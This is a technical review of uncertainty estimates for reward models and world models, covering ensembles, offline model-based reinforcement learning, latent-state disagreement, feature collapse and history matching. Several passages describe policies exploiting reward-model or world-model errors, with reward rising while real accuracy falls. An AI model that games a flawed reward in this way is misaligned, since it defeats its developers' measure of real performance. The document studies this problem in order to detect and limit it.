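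Adding more reward models of the same kind has a limit, because averaging them does not remove a bias they all share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as independently drawn reward models are added to an average, the true reward of the optimized policy approaches that of a policy optimized for the models' expected score, which includes any shared bias. The gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in practice. When several models evaluated the answers, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

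## Do uncertainty estimates show when a world model is wrong?

Ensembles have a good record of detecting errors in world models that predict a few physical quantities, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. Their record is worse with models that predict learned features of camera images, which many newer robot planners use.

### Ensembles over physical states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which limits how much model errors compound by running short rollouts from states in the real data. MBPO needed less real experience than earlier methods with world models and matched the final performance of the best methods without one.

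Two methods from 2020 deal with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real environment. No new data will correct the world model's mistakes, so the policy has to avoid exploiting them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lowered the reward of every imagined step by a multiple of its uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

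The penalty comes from a bound. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. A wrong prediction can then change the value of everything that follows by at most a fixed multiple of $u$. Subtracting that multiple at every step gives a predicted total that can't exceed the policy's true total. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$ in size and each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, a large enough weight is

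$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 99. An uncertainty of 0.01 then reduces a step's reward by 0.99, almost the maximum possible reward for a step.

In practice, nobody has a $u$ with this guarantee. Yu and colleagues trained networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, used the largest standard deviation as $u$, and chose $\lambda$ by hand. This $u$ includes randomness that the networks have learned to model, and it can be small even when their predicted means differ, so it doesn't measure disagreement between them. With this $u$, a simulated cheetah still learned to jump from recordings of running, with a total reward of 4,017 compared with 1,809 for the best recording.

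Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a cutoff instead. They trained four networks and measured the largest gap between any two predictions:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\,\lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a)\rVert$$

If the gap exceeds the cutoff, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step earns a large negative reward. MOPO's penalty lets a policy cross an uncertain state if enough reward lies beyond it, whereas MOReL ends the rollout there. MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. In a separate check, a policy's predicted reward never rose far above its real reward during training, which suggests the cutoff prevented exploitation.

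### Letting uncertainty set the length of a rollout

Stopping a rollout early can also introduce error. After $H$ steps, another network, the value function, has to estimate all later reward, and its estimate is often too high for actions outside the data. The estimate has a weight of $\gamma^H$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 256. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, therefore removed the fixed limit on length and used the disagreement among 100 networks to decide when to stop.

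Their cutoff is a quantile of the disagreement over the recorded data. At 0.9, a rollout stops when disagreement is higher than at 90% of the recorded steps. If the disagreement at each imagined step were an independent draw from the recorded steps, a rollout would last about 10 steps on average at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At 1.0, a rollout stops only when disagreement exceeds its highest value in the data. The table shows average scores on two standard collections of simulated walking and running tasks.

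| Quantile | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |

The strict cutoffs failed because the value function came to greatly overestimate returns. With the loosest cutoff, a quarter of the rollouts typically lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Adding a penalty like MOPO's made little difference on average when the penalty was small, and cut the D4RL score to 57.4 when it was large. But a penalty raised the score on one dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, so the best use of uncertainty varies by task.

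Ni and colleagues avoided cutoffs above the highest value in the data, so the table shows the harm from stopping too soon but not from never stopping. They also tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common in such research, but a developer who had only recordings couldn't do it. The method did badly on mazes with sparse rewards and narrow data, where it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best rival with a world model.

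An uncertainty cutoff applied to each step separately can miss an error that builds up over many slightly uncertain steps. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the accumulated error and stops a rollout when its predictions are too corrupted, which allowed considerably longer rollouts. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses a cutoff while training the world model itself. It ends a rollout once the average uncertainty passes a level set during a warm-up period, but always keeps the first four steps.

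The usual training objective may also be a poor basis for long-range uncertainty, because it scores only one-step predictions. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) instead trains networks on whole trajectories. Their last layer is Bayesian, like the linear reward head, and the training score grows only linearly with large errors, so a few of them don't dominate it. Across 18 systems, long predictions became more accurate and their spread matched the outcomes better. Training on trajectories isn't enough by itself. If the earlier layers are fixed and each step starts from the true state, summing the ordinary log-likelihood along a trajectory gives the same solution as one-step training, once the prior's weight is adjusted.

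### Rollouts that drift toward familiar states

A world model for camera images usually uses an encoder to turn each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state instead of the next image's pixels. Ensemble members can also predict different latent states, but the distance between two latent states has no fixed physical meaning.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this disagreement reveals errors in long rollouts. They used two versions of the recurrent world model behind Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, one with continuous latent states and one with discrete ones. They trained each version on four simulated control tasks, with five random seeds per task, and added an ensemble of five predictors of the next latent state. They also added a decoder to translate latent states into body positions.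 For each 50-step rollout, they replayed the chosen actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the real ones.

For every seed and task, rollouts started from the ten states with the lowest disagreement (familiar states) and the ten with the highest (unfamiliar states). From familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error in body position grew. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level of the familiar ones, although the error remained large. Replays showed that the controller had not brought the real robot back to a familiar posture, so the fall in disagreement was not a good sign.

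Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of familiar latent states that the model's predictions move toward regardless of where they start. When they projected rollouts onto two dimensions, the rollouts that started from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of those from familiar states. A model of physical states became unstable instead when it started from unfamiliar states, and its uncertainty rose. They describe the projections as observations rather than definitive findings.

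An invented example shows how disagreement can fall while error grows. A robot stays at position 5, but the world model predicts that it moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 0 at each step. Familiar positions are near 0. Suppose the ensemble's disagreement equals the model's error on the next step, which is the best an ensemble could do.

| Step | Imagined position | Disagreement | Total error |
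|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 4.46 |

The disagreement correctly measures the error in the next step from the imagined position, but it doesn't show whether the robot would be at that position. In this example, adding up the disagreement of all earlier steps would give exactly the total error, which is a reason to track accumulated uncertainty. In a system where small differences grow over time, even the sum would be too small.

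The drift also affected predicted rewards, which were accurate when the model received a new image before each prediction but systematically too high in pure imagination, without new images. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar latent states are largely those in which the robot does well, so the model predicts success when a rollout drifts toward them. A planner that relied on low disagreement would then accept some of the rollouts with the most overestimated rewards.

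### When the floor turns slippery

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, asked whether disagreement between predictors rises when the physical world changes. They used the world model DINO-WM to plan for a simulated pusher that moves a T-shaped block. The model's encoder is DINOv2, a general image network that stays fixed while the predictors learn. They trained three predictors and used a small additional network to read the block's position from the latent state, which let them measure errors in pixels.

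In pure imagination, the model receives no new images, so a change in the floor can't affect its disagreement. The researchers therefore used the predictors to forecast one step ahead from the last three real images. They ran 200 rollouts with and without each change, using the same starting states and actions. The table shows how each quantity changed, with 1 meaning no difference. The residual is the gap between the predicted latent state and the one that followed.

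| Change | Error in block position | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher contact friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The shove figures were measured at the moment of the shove, before any input image showed it. Two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times normal. A lighting change that left the physics identical produced the largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor.

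The residual did respond to the physical changes, but computing it requires the next image. A robot can use it to detect that something has changed, but a planner can't use it to compare actions before taking them.

Disagreement generally rises when the block moves more, so a change in the amount of motion might have produced these results. On the slippery floor, however, the block moved almost twice as far per step, which should have raised disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak compared steps with similar amounts of motion, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups. Disagreement had also seemed to fall steadily as contact friction increased, but most of that fall disappeared in the same comparison, so they didn't count it as evidence.

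### Why a larger ensemble wouldn't help

The images contain evidence of the slippery floor. A simple classifier given the same three-image windows could tell slippery from normal with moderate success, scoring a slippery window higher than a normal one 77% of the time. The predictors, however, make almost no use of how the block has moved.

Khan and Šiljak showed this by changing the two older images in each window. In one test, they replaced them with copies of the current image, which removed all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, where the block typically slid 46 pixels across the three images, this replacement changed the one-step latent error by less than 3%. In another test, they replaced the older images with images from a different rollout, and the error rose by 6% to 65%. So the predictors use the older images, but mainly for information about what is in the scene.

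This is why disagreement can't register the change. Suppose the block is in the same place in two scenes, at rest in one and sliding in the other, and the pusher makes the same move in both. A predictor that uses only the block's position and the action gives the same answer for both scenes. If every member of the ensemble works this way, every statistic of their predictions is also the same in both scenes, regardless of the ensemble's size. The members share an error because none of them uses the block's motion, which would reveal it. Starting them from different random weights wouldn't help unless some of them learned to use the motion.

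The predictors could do well in training without learning this, because on the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the action nearly determine the next image. Training on many kinds of floor would probably fix this failure, but the next change might be in something else that never varied in training. Khan and Šiljak suggest predictors that infer properties such as friction from recent motion, as some controllers for legged robots already do.

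The three predictors ignore motion, which explains why their disagreement doesn't rise but not why it falls. It may fall because a sliding block more often ends up away from the pusher, and in those scenes all three predict that nothing will happen.

The study covers one task and one world model. Its three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM model, and their errors on new data were more than twice as large. Better training would change how much the predictors disagree, and therefore the alarm rates. Undertraining is less likely to affect the main comparisons because they are ratios between paired rollouts, and the published model also failed to account for the block's motion. The network that estimates the block's position adds error, but correcting for this increased the slippery-floor effect from 2.79 to 3.04.

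### Where disagreement still ranks errors

In the Push-T task, where a pusher moves a T-shaped block, disagreement was useful as long as the physics stayed the same and the model predicted only one step. Its rank correlation with the error in block position was 0.56. In imagined rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement and error both grow with time, so pooling all the steps of a rollout makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did.

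Over 50 imagined steps, disagreement in the Push-T model kept rising, with no sign of an attractor, whereas in *Biased Dreams* disagreement in Dreamer's model stayed low or fell. The two models have different architectures, and Dreamer's learns its encoder along with its dynamics, but neither study establishes which difference explains the results. A cutoff on disagreement might never stop a bad rollout in Dreamer's model. In the Push-T model it would eventually stop every rollout, but would be poor at picking out the worst ones.

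Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar limit with five predictors that also use a fixed DINOv2 encoder. On a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. Khan and Šiljak saw the same weakness when they gave their model unusual actions. After ten steps, the physical error was 2.6 times its normal level, but disagreement was only 1.2 times its normal level.

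In the five-predictor ensemble, an equal mix of disagreement and distance from the training data ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. When Vakalis applied the same mix to two other kinds of world model, it lowered the correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other. Distance alone was much worse in both. A developer would therefore have to test such a mix on each new model before relying on it.

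The correlation of 0.68 is with error in the predicted features, which can be a poor guide to physical error. Vakalis tested three models of another type by comparing the real and predicted effects of small changes in the robot's actions five steps later. The overall predicted change in the features pointed in nearly the right direction. But the part that encoded the robot's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large, so predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate.

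### Learned trust signals

Some researchers train the world model to produce its own measure of trust. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, did this for models whose latent states consist of discrete categories. Such a model normally turns a list of raw scores into probabilities for the next state. Wen and colleagues first convert the scores into amounts of evidence, one for each category. If the total is $S$, the model's doubt about the transition is

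$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

where $W$ is a constant equal to 2. With no evidence, the doubt is 1. It falls to 0.5 when $S$ is 2 and to 0.01 when $S$ is 198. The predicted probabilities are a mixture of the evidence and a uniform distribution, and the doubt is the weight of the uniform part.

During training, a penalty pushes the evidence toward zero for every transition, while learning to predict the recorded transitions pushes it back up. Evidence should therefore stay high only for state-action pairs like those in the data. Its size also depends on the strength of the penalty, so it isn't a literal count of examples. In one run, the one-step error fell about 25-fold during training while the one-step doubt only halved, so a given level of doubt doesn't correspond to a fixed size of error.

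Trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt, and trust in a rollout is the product over its steps. Ten steps with a trust of 0.9 each give a rollout trust of about 0.35. When the agent compares plans, it multiplies each imagined reward by the trust accumulated up to that point, so rewards after a very doubtful step hardly count. This product can't rise again when a rollout returns to familiar states, though disagreement at a single step can fall.

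Wen and colleagues tested the method on four world models. In a simulated maze, they opened a room that had been closed during training. The method assigned higher doubt to a view of the new room than to a familiar view 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. An ensemble of three Dreamer models did so only 21% of the time, which is worse than chance, because its members' predictions usually differed less for the new room than for familiar views. Replacing the real actions in imagined rollouts with random ones raised the doubt in every setting, by a factor of 1.15 to 5.6. In another test, the doubt crossed an alarm level before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot.

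The evidence that trust identifies inaccurate steps is weaker. Later steps in a rollout are usually less accurate, and on three control tasks, discarding the latest steps removed about as much error as discarding the least trusted ones. But when steps were compared only with others at the same depth, discarding the least trusted fifth still reduced the error on all three tasks, by up to 23%.

The method also shortened a run through the maze from 362 steps to 190. The agent entered a dead end that the researchers had repainted after training, and a rule made it turn back when its estimated uncertainty stayed high for three frames. Without the rule, the same agent circled there for more than 200 steps. This comparison uses only one pair of runs. The walls had not moved, so a change in appearance triggered the rule, much like the lighting change that misled the Push-T ensemble. Turning back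 helped because the policy happened to behave badly in the repainted dead end. If the policy had still worked there, turning back could have wasted time.

The main experiments changed the actions, the wall colors or the maze layout, but not the laws of motion. The same network produces both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate, so if it did not model how a block slides, its uncertainty estimate would probably not rise on a slippery floor.

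## What goes wrong in high dimensions?

Simulators usually have a few dozen adjustable inputs at most, but a reward model may use 4,096 features, and a world model may predict images with many thousands of pixels. In that many dimensions, the formulas for distance, variance and implausibility still give results, but these can be nearly useless.

### Distance loses meaning

Suppose ordinary responses have $D$ independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. A response's squared distance from the center is the sum of its squared features, which has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$. If one feature shifts by ten standard deviations, the squared distance rises by $10^2 = 100$ on average, whatever $D$ is. But the standard deviation of the squared distance grows with $D$, so the same shift becomes harder to detect from that distance.

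| Dimensions | Standard deviation of squared distance | Effect of the shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 100 | 14 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 2.2 |
| 4,096 | 90.5 | 1.1 |

Suppose a developer sets an alarm to flag the most distant 5% of ordinary responses. In 10 dimensions, it would catch almost every response with one extreme feature, but in 4,096 it would catch only about 30% of them. Shifting all 4,096 features by 0.2 standard deviations would affect the squared distance more than the one extreme feature does.

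Rescaling the features doesn't help. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice for such alarms, adjusts for each feature's variance and the correlations between features, but in this example it equals the ordinary distance. Knowing which features matter would help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They used the Mahalanobis distance to separate ordinary images from unusual ones, and measured the chance that an unusual image gets a larger distance than an ordinary one. Keeping only the 32 to 256 most useful directions raised that chance by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unusual images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of unusual images made detection worse on others.

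### Choosing a length scale

A Gaussian process with the usual smooth covariance function gives two inputs a distance $r$ apart a correlation of $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. In the cloud of ordinary responses, the squared distance between two random points averages $2D$. The table compares a fixed length scale of 3 with one that grows as $\sqrt{D}$. The last column covers pairs whose squared distance is within one standard deviation of the average.

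| Dimensions | Typical correlation, $\ell = 3$ | Range of correlations, $\ell = \sqrt{D}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| 4,096 | about $10^{-198}$ | 0.36 to 0.38 |

With the fixed length scale, the variance stays at its prior value at every new point in 4,096 dimensions, because each one is treated as unlike any measured point. If the length scale instead grows with the dimension, all points look almost equally similar to one another. After 100 exact measurements at random points, the predicted standard deviation at a typical new point is then about 80% of its prior value. Moving that point along one feature by ten of that feature's standard deviations raises the predicted standard deviation by less than 1%.

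Despite this, recent work supports the growing length scale, at least for Bayesian optimization. This method searches for the highest value of a function that can be measured only a limited number of times. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements so far and uses it to choose the next one. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, gave the length scale a prior that grows with $\sqrt{D}$ and found that the standard method then beat several elaborate ones. *BO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark, calls this arguably the simplest solution so far. Part of the earlier trouble came from how the length scale was fitted. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that with a badly chosen starting value, the likelihood can be so flat that the fitting procedure never changes the length scale. With a prior that favors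 long length scales, the procedure does change it.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that a length scale growing faster than $\sqrt{D}$ would leave a prior over constant functions only. They tried the smoothest alternative, a Bayesian linear model. The plain version often failed because its mean and variance both grow toward the edges of the allowed region, which sent the search to the corners. Once they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, the linear model matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 inputs, using 1,000 measurements. The sphere makes the prior variance equal everywhere. This fixes the search, but it would also remove the unlimited growth in variance that made a linear penalty cautious in the example of the overly detailed responses.

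These results are about finding high values, and are weak evidence about whether the variance shows where a model is wrong. When Doumont and colleagues trained on 400 evenly scattered points and tested on 100 others, the linear models were usually less accurate than the standard Gaussian process. When they trained on 400 points from an actual search and predicted the next 100, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Doumont and colleagues suggest that the search stays in a small neighborhood, where a complicated function is nearly linear. Bayesian optimization also corrects its model by measuring the true value at every point it chooses, whereas a frozen reward model isn't corrected while a language model is trained against it.

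### Feature collapse

Developers can measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between raw texts or images. This works only if unusual inputs have unusual features. A network can map unusual inputs to nearly the same features as training inputs, a problem called feature collapse. A Gaussian process that uses those features will then have low variance for the unusual inputs too.

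Ordinary training tends to produce features that omit whatever all the training examples have in common. In a collection of X-rays, every image is an X-ray, so that fact doesn't help a network tell one disease from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network keeps only the information it needs for its labels, its features contain nothing about properties that were constant in training. Real networks don't compress that thoroughly, but the effect is still large. Detectors built on networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits when the cutoff was set to accept 95% of ordinary medical images.

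One remedy is to make the network preserve distances. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, and $d$ is a distance between inputs, the requirement is

$$L_1\,d(x_1,x_2) \le \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \le L_2\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps the features smooth. Many networks consist of residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input. If $g$ shrinks every distance to at most a fraction $c$ of its size, with $c$ below 1, then the layer as a whole changes distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Developers control $c$ with spectral normalization, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

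The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, it allows distances to shrink by a factor of about 1,000 or grow by a factor of 58. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that most researchers let $c$ exceed 1 because it works better, but this voids the guarantee. Under mild conditions, such networks still preserve distances between blurred versions of the images. Xu and colleagues used a reward model of this kind to decide when to consult a stronger judge, but they normalized only the linear output layer of each block, which doesn't by itself bound the whole block.

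The remedy works almost perfectly on a toy problem in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), where a distance-preserving network, unlike a plain one, was not certain far from its training data. Results on realistic images are mixed. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested how well different uncertainty estimates separate a network's wrong answers from its right ones as images degrade, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SNGP and DDU are both distance-preserving, but SNGP ends in a Gaussian process, while DDU measures how densely the training data fill the nearby feature space.

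| Method | Corrupted small photos | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving in changing light and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Random dropout | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| An ordinary network's own doubt | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as the only method of its kind that consistently beats an ordinary network's uncertainty estimates, although the two performed equally well on the driving scenes. Strengthening the distance constraint didn't reliably improve the estimates. They suspect the underlying distance is the problem, because adding up pixel differences poorly measures how much two images differ in content. Researchers still use the approach, for example in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

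Another remedy is to use features from a layer before they collapse. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, look for a middle layer whose features separate the classes well but still vary between images of the same class. They fit a probability model to those features without retraining the network. Their method matched or outperformed methods that require spectral normalization.

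Yang and colleagues instead add a second network, trained on varied images and never adjusted to the narrow task. With a cutoff that accepted 95% of ordinary images, its features let through 0.9% of images from other domains, compared with 38.9% for a pretrained network fine-tuned on the task. But the unadjusted features also let through 79.7% of images from the right domain that showed an unfamiliar class. They therefore use the unadjusted network as a first filter and the task's own network for the remaining images. Reward models are usually fine-tuned language models, so a developer could keep an untouched copy of the original for the same purpose. However, Yang and colleagues tested only images, and the slippery-floor experiment showed that an unadjusted encoder doesn't help if the predictors on top of it ignore the information it preserves.

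### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Li and colleagues argue that better features won't fix these detectors, because the detectors measure the wrong thing. People use them to judge whether an input comes from a different source, but they measure how unusual its features are or how unsure the network is about its label.

Feature distance and label uncertainty can both fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network trained to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than chance. Across 14 image networks, detectors based on label uncertainty that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of unusual ones on average.

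Detection improved slowly as networks grew. Even with the largest network, which had learned from images across the internet, a classifier trained on both ordinary and unusual images still had an error above 5% on the hardest set. Training networks to be unsure about a collection of odd images improved detection of most new objects but lowered accuracy by over ten percentage points on familiar objects in degraded images.

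The argument can also apply to ensembles and Bayesian methods. As ordinary data accumulate, their epistemic uncertainty about the network's weights disappears, even though unusual inputs still exist. In a small experiment with a Bayesian final layer, detection of unusual inputs got worse as the training set grew. But the argument doesn't hold in general, because it assumes that ordinary data eventually determine every weight. In a linear reward head, the weight on a feature stays uncertain if that feature never differs within a pair, however many comparisons are in the training set.

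Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would not find the valid region of a reward model or world model, because that region depends on the model's error. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors based on the network's uncertainty accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset, which they count as a failure. But SNLI uses the same task, so the network may well answer those examples correctly, and rejecting them would be unnecessary. They also fault uncertainty-based detectors for flagging ordinary images that show several objects at once, though a developer who cares about errors might want those images flagged.

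Postels and colleagues found that distance-preserving methods were competitive at spotting unusual images, but most of them were poor at ranking errors.

### Screening many outputs at once

History matching has a related problem when a model predicts many quantities. Suppose a model is correct and has 100 independent outputs with normal errors of the stated size. Each output has a 0.27% chance of missing by more than three standard deviations. The chance that at least one does so is

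$$1 - 0.9973^{100} = 0.24$$

A developer who screens on the largest implausibility would therefore discard the correct model 24% of the time. The usual fix, described on the *Alternatives* page of the mogp-emulator software manual, is to screen on the second- or third-largest implausibility instead. In this example, that lowers the chance of a wrongful rejection to 3% or 0.3%, respectively. According to the manual, the purpose is to prevent one bad emulator from ruling out a good setting. The fix relies on the errors being independent. If one flaw pushes ten outputs over the cutoff together, screening on the third-largest implausibility rejects the model just as screening on the largest would. The fix also makes it harder to reject a model that gets one crucial output badly wrong.

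The multivariate measure uses all the outputs together:

$$I^2 = (\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{f})^\top V^{-1} (\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{f})$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector of observations, $\mathbf{f}$ is the vector of predictions, and $V$ is the covariance matrix of all the acknowledged errors. Suppose a world model predicts the positions of the two ends of a rod. The developer expects errors with a standard deviation of 1 at each end and a correlation of 0.9, because the ends move together. If both predictions are too high by 2, $I^2$ is 4.2. If one is too high by 2 and the other too low by 2, $I^2$ is 80, far above the usual cutoff of 10.6 for two outputs. The largest single implausibility is 2 in both cases, so it would not reveal that the second pair of predictions gets the rod's length wrong.

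The developer has to supply the correlation, which affects whether a prediction is ruled out. With a correlation of zero, $I^2$ would be 8 in both cases and neither prediction would be ruled out. $V$ has 5,050 separate entries for 100 outputs, and about 34 million for a climate field with 8,192 grid cells. The cutoff is also harder to justify. The usual cutoff for 100 outputs is about 140, which assumes normal errors. A Chebyshev-type bound that gives the same guarantee without that assumption needs a cutoff of 20,000, which would rule out almost nothing.

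*History matching for functional data* (Kanai, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this burden when comparing whole tsunami waves. The method combines discrepancy and measurement error into a single variance, then measures the mismatch between two curves by averaging over random projections. As a result, the developer can no longer say which parts of the curve the model is likely to get wrong, and two different curves can occasionally have a mismatch of zero.

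### Ruling out everything by compressing the outputs

Analysts usually compress large fields. They run the simulator many times, find the few patterns that explain most of the variation between runs, and describe each field by how much of each pattern it contains. *Uncertainty quantification for computer models with spatial output using calibration-optimal bases* (Salter, Williamson and colleagues, 2018) shows how this compression can make a correct model look impossible.

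The test function had six parameters and produced a 10-by-10 grid. The observations came from running it at a known setting and adding noise, so a good match certainly existed. Four patterns explained over 95% of the variation across 60 runs. But the observations had a strong diagonal stripe that was rare among the runs, and the four patterns couldn't reproduce it. Screening the reconstructed fields ruled out every setting, including the true one. Screening the four pattern weights instead kept 3.8% of the parameter space, but ruled out 58% of the settings that matched.

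The patterns that vary most between runs aren't necessarily the ones needed to describe reality. As a quick check, Salter and colleagues suggest compressing the observations, reconstructing them and seeing whether the result would pass the cutoff. If it wouldn't, screening would rule out even a perfect model. They address this by mixing some of the rarer patterns into the leading ones. In the test, screening with five mixed patterns kept 31.5% of the space, including all the good settings. Two more waves of screening cut that to 2%.

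The remedy can't create a pattern that none of the runs contains, and it still needs a sensible discrepancy. For a Canadian climate model, Salter and colleagues based theirs on the color scale that the modelers use to check maps by eye, where white means an acceptable error. No parameter setting could pass for any of the three fields they examined when they treated the edge of the white band as three standard deviations, and none could pass for two of the fields even when they treated it as one. In a follow-up, *Efficient calibration for high-dimensional computer model output using basis methods* (2019), screening ruled out either none of the parameter space or about half of it, depending on which of two standard cutoffs was used.

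World models that predict compressed images could have the same weakness. A small object may account for very little of the variation between training images but still determine whether a plan succeeds.

### Why more runs can't fill the space

History matching can search a simulator's parameter space with few runs largely because the output varies smoothly with the parameters, and partly because each output usually depends on only some of them. Iskauskas and colleagues build each emulator on those active parameters and treat the effect of the others as a small extra uncertainty.

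Text is much harder to cover with measurements. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, while the largest training set in the overoptimization experiments had 300,000 comparisons. Inserting the word "not" can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so measuring one response may reveal little about similarly worded ones. Waves also shrink the set of model settings under consideration, but not the set of questions that users might ask.

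Compressing the unknowns can make a search feasible when the possibilities have a known structure. Shishaev, Shirokov and colleagues (2026), in *An ensemble of graph generative models for assisted history matching*, adjusted a model of an oil field with two unknown rock properties in each of 56,715 cells. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated versions of each rock layer, then searched over 160 numbers that the networks could turn into a complete field. The adjusted models reproduced the field's oil and water production. But the search can't find a geological feature that was missing from the training versions, and the networks may be less reliable between clusters of training versions.

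The same trade-off applies to the cloud of responses with 4,096 features. If a developer knows ten features that matter, including the extreme one, the shift of ten standard deviations again stands out by 22. Length scales and covariance matrices also become manageable. If the extreme feature isn't among the ten, the shift has no effect on the distance. Feature collapse already loses information in this way, and compressing the features further can't recover it. Even with the right ten features, a response can be typical in all of them and still get the wrong score.

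## What do fresh measurements from reality add?

The direct way to learn about a model's discrepancy is to measure reality and subtract the model's output. Distance, disagreement and predicted variance need no new measurements, but they can miss an error that nothing inside the model reveals. A robot's sensors supply a new measurement after every step, but for a reward model, someone has to label a response or write a program that checks it.

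### Turning measured errors into a limit

Conformal prediction turns a list of measured errors into a limit on the next one. The developer freezes the model, measures its error on $n$ fresh cases and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To keep the probability that the next error exceeds the limit to at most $\alpha$, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets the limit to the error in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is the 90th smallest error.

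The proof is a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable.

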